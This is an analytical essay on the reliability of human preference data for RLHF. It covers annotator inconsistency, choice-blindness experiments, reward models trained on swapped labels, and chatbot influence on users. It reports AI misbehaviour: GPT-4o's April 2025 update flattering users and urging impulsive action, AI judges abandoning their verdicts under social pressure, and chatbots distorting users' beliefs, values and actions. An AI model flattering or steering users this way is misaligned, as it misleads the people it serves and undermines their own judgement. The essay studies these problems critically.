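The 35.7% overstates inconsistency because it includes the four pairs in which people should have given different ratings. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs came from people who gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues thought was worse. In the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points. That is still a lot, but three pairs are too few to show how common the problem is.

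The PRISM figures have a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. In an appendix, they count 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. Their main analysis found 19.9% at the same similarity threshold. PRISM contains about 42,000 pairs of different models' answers to the same opening prompt, and these probably make up most of the pairs in the appendix. If so, an annotator who scored one model's answer 15 points above another's was stating a preference rather than being inconsistent.

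Even some of the 44 identical cases may not be repeated judgements. After the opening exchange, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at once, and these could occasionally be identical. A person who saw two copies of an answer might feel obliged to score them differently, or might rate one and ignore the other. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

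The 44 cases also provide little evidence about the value judgements that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues. Only four involved contested values, while 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and eight involved facts. Chatbots often answer a greeting in the same words, so greetings are more likely to produce identical pairs. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, but this follows almost automatically from the researchers' rule that nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about them.

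### Do inconsistent annotators change what counts as harmful?

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. They repeatedly drew five people and took their majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the threshold. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

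The 18.6% does not match the detailed results. Compared with using all the annotators, the verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when the researchers drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine two separate comparisons. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts for PluriHarms, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many.

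The inconsistency score is a bigger concern because it measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, not whether they contradict each other. It divides the variance of those ratings by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose one annotator rates all five privacy prompts 85, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first annotator's variance is zero, so she counts as perfectly consistent. The second annotator's variance is 800. If random sets of her ratings vary about as much, her ratio is close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts range from harmless to dangerous by design, so the second annotator may be the more careful judge. The 13-point gap could simply mean that people who consider a whole theme dangerous give higher ratings.

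Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data, so they leave open whether filtering would improve one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) offers some encouragement. It introduces a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the true label from their noisy answers. The resulting models outperformed standard RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks. But the method assumes that a true label exists, so its success doesn't show how to handle questions on which an annotator has no view.

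### Noise, averages and inattention

Developers could reply that they can already handle noisy annotators by giving each one a separate reliability and allowing some items to be harder than others. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this treats an answer with no information about a person's values as a noisier version of one that has some. For non-attitudes, the reply seems better than they allow, because a model that correctly gives somebody a reliability of zero will learn nothing from their answers. But developers need repeated ratings to estimate reliability well for particular kinds of question, so a richer noise model doesn't remove the need for the tests.

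Another reply is that inconsistencies average out over many annotators. This works when the differences go in both directions, as they did for one of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms. More than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two prompts about security flaws, but the averages were only 1.1 points apart because some people rated the first prompt higher and others the second. For the two reactor prompts, the averages differed by 14.9 points. The wording may have biased people, as in the road-safety problem, but some annotators may have seen a real difference, since one version asks for more power output, which might sound less alarming to a layperson.

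Annotators might also just be careless. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that the wording and content of the items made a difference. This only partly answers the objection, because the PRISM task took 70 minutes on average and a person can pass a check and then stop reading. Carelessness is an obvious explanation for why one person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Whether that person was careless or had no view hardly matters for training, since the ratings are useless either way, but the cause matters more when people change a considered judgement.

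### Changing a moral judgement

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of children, time spent waiting and years of life a transplant would give them. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in random order so that people would not recognize the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed every attention check.

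On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to decide. Inattention is a poor explanation for this pattern, because careless people would be unlikely to slow down for hard cases.

A person might choose the patient with children on Monday and the one with more years to gain on Thursday because she has decided that having children shouldn't count. She might also have been tired on one of the days. Her choices are the same either way. Consider two people who see this comparison six times, where A and B stand for the patients:

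- Person 1: A, A, A, B, B, B
- Person 2: A, B, B, A, B, A

Both annotators have a consistency score of 0.5, but the first seems more likely to have changed her mind. But she may have started to use a simpler rule because she was bored. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know people's reasons, since choices alone rarely reveal why those choices changed.

They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some people relied on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them, as in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments on noises. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. That may be noise too, because a model fitted to 60 erratic choices will change from session to session even if the person's values don't. The researchers' measure also adds up these changes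 over time, so it can only rise.

The instability made people harder to predict. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Predictions for the least stable group generally got worse as more time passed after training.

If a developer gives more weight to recent answers, an annotator who has changed her mind for good reason gets the AI system she now wants, but a tired annotator gets one that reflects her tiredness. Excluding inconsistent annotators would discard the answers of both, along with those of some people who took the hardest choices most seriously.

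### Consistent preferences that a chatbot helped to form

Annotators can also pass consistency tests with answers that a developer might want to question. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "comforting", and each could apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to detect it. The experiments on wine and keyboards showed that people can also give answers that are consistent with each other but based on an arbitrary starting point.

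The nurse's wish to move to Melbourne could pass every test even if a chatbot gave it to her. Suppose she still wants to go when a researcher asks her two weeks later, in different words and with the cities in the opposite order. She also says her career matters more to her than it used to, which is consistent with wanting to move, and she has handed in her notice, so her stated preference predicts what she does. Her preference is genuine by the standards in the table, and it may well be genuine in every sense that matters to her. But the tests only examine how a preference behaves once a person has it, so they can't show where it came from.

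A filter based on these tests could favour preferences that chatbots helped to form. If the nurse leaves the conversation with a clear story about why she should go, she will probably answer more consistently than a colleague who is still weighing up a similar offer. The filter would then keep the nurse's ratings and drop the colleague's. Nobody has tested whether this happens. Asking people to explain their preferences would not be enough, because people sometimes give reasons for choices they never made.

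### Training people to fit the algorithm

When people's answers don't fit the formula, developers usually try to improve the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers instead. They used a simple game in which a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Participants watched two short clips of the car and chose the one they preferred, and an algorithm estimated these point values from their choices.

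The algorithm needs a theory of what makes a clip better. Under the partial-return model, people compare the points scored during each clip. Under the regret model, they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal, so the best it can score is 50 − 5 = 45:

- Clip A: the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. It scores −3 + 2 = −1 and ends up eight moves from the goal. The best final score is now −1 + 50 − 8 = 41, so its regret is 45 − 41 = 4.
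- Clip B: the car makes three moves straight towards the goal. It scores −3 and ends up two moves away. The best final score is still −3 + 50 − 2 = 45, so its regret is 0.

Clip A scores two points more, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose clip B 98% of the time. If people choose B because the car is playing well, an algorithm that assumes partial return will incorrectly infer what they value.

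Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the point values, then tried three ways of making their choices fit either the partial return model or the regret model. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, taught participants to calculate it, or changed only the question. For the question change, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

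| Intervention | Target model | Did choices move towards it? | Did the algorithm learn the points better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
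| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Apart from the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the last column by comparing learning curves. When people trained on regret switched to a different game, the algorithm learned better even though their choices had not moved towards the regret model, so chance may explain some of the gains. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the car to random places. Neither new question moved choices significantly towards the model it was meant to promote, and one moved them towards the other model.

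Displaying the figures would not work outside a game, because a developer who already knew the points would not need to ask. Training and rewording are practical, but most RLHF for chatbots compares single answers, where the two models make much the same predictions. The choice of model matters more when people judge a long series of actions.

In the game, the interventions seem to correct the measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the interventions changed how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. That is plausible when the values are a list of points that participants have just learned and researchers can check the algorithm's answer against the list.

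The nurse has no such list. If a developer asks her which of two answers has the better immediate outcomes, she might pick the encouraging one because it lets her stop worrying. If asked which reflects better decision-making, she might pick the one that includes a question about what she would miss in Leeds. If she already has a preference, one of the developer's questions may bring it out better than the other. But if she is still forming one, the developer's question helps determine what it will be, and there is no existing preference to check her choice against.

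Training annotators would also make consistency tests less informative. Someone who has learned a rule can apply it the same way next week, or when the question is reworded, whether or not the rule reflects anything they care about. The developer would then see stable answers that fit the formula, partly because the developer had taught people to give them.

A specific question is still useful when the developer openly wants a specific judgement, such as whether an answer is accurate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting a separate set of answers for each preference model and using both sets. In their example, answers based on partial return show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

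## Annotators who defend choices they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people notice when they get the option they rejected. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

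People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Some of the reasons could only be about the swapped face, such as liking dark hair when the original choice was blonde. Others could only be about the original choice, such as liking a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. So people could miss the swap and still remember something about why they had made their original choice.

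Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found in *Magic at the Marketplace* that shoppers at a supermarket tasting stall also missed at least two-thirds of swaps between jams or teas. The shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### How a swap can change later choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues later had 40 people choose from the same pairs of faces a second time (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013). People picked the same face again 93.3% of the time after an ordinary trial, 56.6% after a swap, and 43.8% after a swap they had missed. The 43.8% figure may exaggerate the effect, since people may be more likely to miss a swap when their preference was slight. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem because it includes every swap.

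The researchers tested whether people came to like the rejected face just because they had looked at it for longer. They openly gave another group the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. This group stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% among people who went through the swaps in the same experiment. Their lower rate seems to come from believing that they had chosen the rejected face.

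Political opinions can shift in the same way. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters on 12 issues before Sweden's 2010 election and secretly altered the answers of 113 of them to favour the opposing side. The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the other camp. Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points towards that score on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers the researchers left alone. The paper's headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides includes people who were undecided from the start. Ten percent switched sides and 19% became undecided.

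The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with 56 people in the street and about 3,100 online before the 2015 presidential election. People missed more than half of the altered answers, but nobody in the street who had named a candidate switched. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people explained that their feelings about the other party were too strong, or that the survey had left out what mattered to them. Online participants were also less confident in altered answers, including ones they didn't correct.

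*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested how long such shifts last. Compared with opinions on questions where the answer was left unaltered, opinions on questions with altered answers moved 12.8 points out of 100 towards the false answer within minutes, and 4.6 points of that shift remained a week later. Among people who accepted a false answer, the shift was considerably larger if they had to argue for it than if they only had to confirm it. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

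### Fifty annotators and the morning star

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the trick to the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After half of the choices, workers saw one answer on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked why. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer.

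One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that explained the link with Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

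Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 91% undetected. AI models sorted the written explanations by which answer they drew on, with manual checks:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Reasons that matched the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
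| Reasons that matched the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Something too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. In more than a third of cases, they gave reasons for their real choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory and barely read the new page. Others may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

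Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, present evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them. But an earlier eye-tracking study described by Johansson and colleagues found that people's pupils widened only when they reported the swap.

### What a missed swap shows about a label

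Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences shapes the data used in RLHF, and that annotators can't detect this. The first experiment does not show this, because the software recorded each choice before the swap, while the participant had both answers on the screen. The 91% measures how rarely people objected to a false record of their choice, not the share of labels that are wrong.

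The experiments with faces suggest that people can miss most swaps and still have repeatable preferences. Participants who missed about two-thirds of the swaps made the same choice again in 93.3% of ordinary trials. They chose again soon after the first choice and may have remembered it, so this does not prove a lasting preference, but it does show that a missed swap is poor evidence of having no preference. Asking annotators to repeat comparisons would have tested this more directly, but Wu did not do so. Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but that could be because many pairs were close or because people have different tastes.

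The experiment does show that people's explanations are an unreliable guide to why they chose. The explanations after missed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not have used length or writing time to tell them apart. This is a problem for Keswani and colleagues' proposal to ask people for their reasons when their answers change. It also means that asking annotators to explain their choice would probably catch few accidental clicks on the wrong answer.

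Better questions may help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 people. For some choices, they handed the photograph back face down, and an interviewer helped the person recall step by step how they had chosen, without asking why. When people then turned over a swapped photograph, they detected the swap 80% of the time, compared with 33% without the interview. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and may have fixed the face in people's memories as much as they revealed their reasons. They would take too long to use for every comparison, but a few could show developers what annotators respond to.

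### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

Developers can also use AI models instead of people to compare answers. Wu tested 15 models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged up to 200 pairs of answers, choosing one from each pair and explaining why. In the next message, Wu calmly referred to the rejected answer as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger.

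Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. This is not a fair comparison with the annotators, because the models could look up their earlier choices and reasons in the conversation.

Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had stated only their choice, not their reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, and three other models also accepted significantly more. Six models still corrected nearly all of the false claims. So some models seem to rely on their written reasons to keep track of what they chose, but this is not true of AI judges in general.

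Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. All 15 are older or smaller than today's leading models, which may behave differently.

A developer who uses an AI judge normally takes its first verdict and doesn't argue with it, so these tests provide little evidence about whether that verdict is any good. It would be more useful to know whether a judge picks the same answer when the order or wording changes, and whether people agree with it. Even a judge that does well on both measures only predicts what people prefer. If annotators form their preferences in response to the question, a judge that imitates them well will reproduce whatever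 the question led them to say.

### Training reward models on swapped labels

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of them. The reward models came in two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

Wu evaluated them on 8,552 comparisons with unswapped labels, using two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. The reward margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over all pairs. If the differences in three pairs are 2, 1 and −0.6, the accuracy is two thirds and the margin is (2 + 1 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. If every difference halves, the margin falls to 0.4 but the accuracy stays the same.

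Random swaps have much the same effect. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A about 2.2 points ahead. Swapping 16.3% of the labels at random changes A's share to:

0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163 = 0.77

A's lead falls to about 1.2 points, but A still wins, as it would at any swap rate below 50%. In Wu's experiment, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the small model's margin, and swapping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Developers often use reward models with 7 billion parameters or more, which might tolerate even more swaps.

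A halved margin is less alarming than it sounds, because a developer can double all the scores. It matters more if the model starts to rank answers differently. The results for the small model were:

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

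The paper's abstract calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but not at 30%. The unswapped model was only about 17 points better than guessing, so a fall of 4.5 points removes about a quarter of that advantage. Still, a developer with no unswapped model for comparison might not notice the fall. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, yet people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

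Wu then used the reward models to select answers, a method called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the first one, two, four and so on, up to all 64. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected answers. When that model also made the selection, choosing from 64 answers raised the final score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%.

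The result at 50% was inevitable because the labels were then random. Pairwise accuracy also fell to chance at that point, so the usual check would have caught the problem. Wu also warns that every reward model gave its chosen answer a higher score when it had more answers to choose from, even the model trained on random labels. This happens with any scoring system, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first two. That is a good reason not to use a reward model's own scores as evidence that training is working.

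The final judge was also imperfect, because nobody knows how many of the original labels were wrong. Wu estimates 10% to 15%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39% for the same dataset. No people rated the selected answers, so the experiment measures agreement with one reward model rather than the answers' quality.

The kind of error also mattered in other studies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's benchmark score only from 0.843 to 0.804. A random label is right about half the time, so this is roughly like swapping one label in eight. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Xu, Ye and colleagues made the chance of a swap depend on the pair of answers, and the accuracy of standard training methods fell sharply as swaps increased.

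### How constructed preferences differ from random swaps

Randomly swapping labels is a poor way to simulate constructed preferences, because these can lean the same way for many people, as they did in the road-safety problem. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators would choose encouragement for the nurse over a question about Leeds. If a differently worded instruction leads a third of those 73, about 24 people, to choose the question instead, encouragement loses by 49 to 51. Swapping 24% of the labels at random would have left it ahead by 62 to 38.

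Wu came closer to this by swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest margins, and nearly destroyed the signal. But Wu reversed the label on every one of these close pairs. Annotators with no view on a close pair would presumably pick each answer about half the time, and annotators who constructed a preference would lean whichever way the question pushed them.

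Wu's experiment may therefore overstate the harm from annotators who have no view and understate the harm from constructed preferences. It also makes that second harm look easier to detect than it is. Wu tested the models on labels without the swaps, but a developer usually tests a reward model on labels from the same annotators, who answered the same question. If the question's wording led them all to favour encouragement, a model that learned the same preference would score well.

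### A chatbot that tells people what they want

Conversations with chatbots resemble choice blindness experiments more closely than RLHF does, because chatbots often tell people what they have said or seem to want. Suppose the nurse says she is leaning slightly towards staying in Leeds, but the chatbot misreads her and sums up her view as wanting to go to Melbourne. She may not correct it. If the chatbot then asks what attracts her most about Melbourne, she has to argue for going, and arguing of this kind increased the shift in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues. If the chatbot stores the summary in its memory, it could present it to her again next week as her own view.

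The summary of her conversation might affect the nurse even without new arguments. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), giving people false feedback about their survey answers made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a while. The researchers believe people infer their views from the answers in front of them. The nurse could do the same with the summary.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot's summary, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect from one. Participants saw what looked like a record of their own answers, whereas a summary is openly someone else's interpretation, and the nurse can scroll up to check it. She would also be more likely to object if she were sure of her view, since Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct altered answers when their original opinions were both extreme and confident. But people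 with firm opinions about a job offer have less need to ask a chatbot, so those who ask may be the least likely to notice a mistake.

A chatbot could ask the nurse whether its summary is right, but her agreement would be weak evidence, because 92% of the Swedish voters accepted a score that put them on the wrong side. Asking her where she stands, and what she was thinking when she reached that position, would be safer if done before she sees any summary. The chatbot could then quote her words to her, including what she said about Leeds.

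## What happens when users' ratings are used for training

If a developer trains a model on the nurse's thumbs-up, the model is rewarded for advice that pleased her that evening, even if the move turns out badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines which real conversations with Claude people rate highly.

### Three ways a conversation can distort a decision

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A chatbot could contribute to each of these in the nurse's case:

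- Reality distortion: it assures her that her mother will cope well without her, which it can't know, and she believes it.
- Value judgement distortion: it tells her that a career should come first at her age, and she adopts this view although family has always mattered more to her.
- Action distortion: it writes the message that tells her sister she is leaving. The message is colder than she feels, but she sends it anyway.

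A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they do next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment options and much of what the patient knows about them. This control makes harm possible, but whether it happens depends on what the doctor does. They counted distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

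This framework assumes that people have their own values and that a chatbot can lead them away from those values. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than preferences about a single case, so the nurse could care deeply about her family and still have no preference about Melbourne. She also cares about her career, so either choice could reflect her values, and the framework doesn't settle how much weight to give family and career.

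### How often it happens

The study covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives most of these rates:

| Distortion of | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
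|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates of actual distortion are probably higher than those in the table, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

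The grades are approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's grade, but that is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A grader that called every conversation "mild" would meet it unless the human chose "severe".

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The rate for education and career was below 1%, although that category presumably includes a lot of homework and job applications as well as questions like the nurse's.

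In most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users asked for the answers they got, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and they seldom challenged them. This is the strongest form of oracle use. The chatbot most often contributed to distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected, rather than by inventing something.

### What people gave a thumbs-up

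For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues turned to a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for each kind of distortion with the share across the whole sample:

| Distortion of | At least moderate potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
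| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The higher ratings for conversations with disempowering potential suggest that training on thumbs-up data could encourage chatbots to give verdicts and write people's messages for them. The researchers found the same pattern in every domain, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain it. But people who ask for verdicts may rate more generously or be more grateful for any reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that helped them think the problem through. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

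The low ratings after distorted actions are limited evidence that users eventually rate bad advice poorly. Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs of actual distortion, so the low ratings partly result from how they identified these cases. The ratings also come only from people who returned to the same conversation.

Suppose 100 people let a chatbot write a difficult message to a relative, and 80 of them press thumbs-up that evening. Thirty of the 80 later regret sending it, but only three change their rating to thumbs-down. The developer now has 77 positive ratings and 3 negative ones, an approval rate of 96%, even though at least 30 people regret sending the message.

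Asking for ratings a month later would catch more of this regret. It would help less with false beliefs, since people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it mostly kept believing it and still rated the conversation favourably. A delayed rating might also miss a change in values. If the chatbot has led the nurse to care more about her career, she will judge the move by her new priorities and may sincerely approve of it.

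### Whether a reward model passes the pattern on

Developers can train with a reward model that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers instead of using raw thumbs-up data. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies, using the best-of-N method that Wu used with swapped labels.

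The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the reward model had more replies to choose from, so it seems neither to favour nor to disfavour them much. Users' apparent liking for such replies therefore does not necessarily carry over to the finished chatbot, perhaps because honesty and harmlessness count against them. But this reward model would not make them much rarer either.

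The test has limits. The AI model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and the conversations were not typical of real use. The result also applies to only one company's reward model, and a developer who gave more weight to users' approval could get a different result.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement itself makes people happier with advice, which the ratings of real conversations can't show. The study involved 2,405 Americans. In two experiments, people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In a third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their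 own lives.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after affirming advice than after disapproving advice, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
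| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The second experiment also varied whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human. They trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its advice influenced them just as much. Labeling a reply as AI-written would probably not protect users from its influence.

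The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of each difference came from the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that the disapproving chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That is harsh, and some users may have done nothing wrong. The disapproving chatbot could have talked people into apologizing, while the affirming one left their intentions much as they were. People may also have rated the affirming chatbot higher because the alternative scolded them, so the ratings don't show that they would prefer it to a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues report that they considered neutral replies, but readers often took these as agreement.

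The results also don't show that people's preferences changed. Someone who learns they were right has less reason to apologize, even if they care about the friendship as much as before.

Even so, random assignment makes this the best evidence that the same advice can both change people's judgements and earn higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They didn't train a model to test this, but OpenAI had already done something similar.

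### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

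A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the frank answer wins:

- Frank: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
- Flattering: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If ratings count for 40%, the flattering answer beats the frank one by 7.2 to 6.8, even though neither answer has changed and the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

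Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. So even a developer that never trains on thumbs-up data can let users' ratings shape its models, by releasing whichever version users like best.

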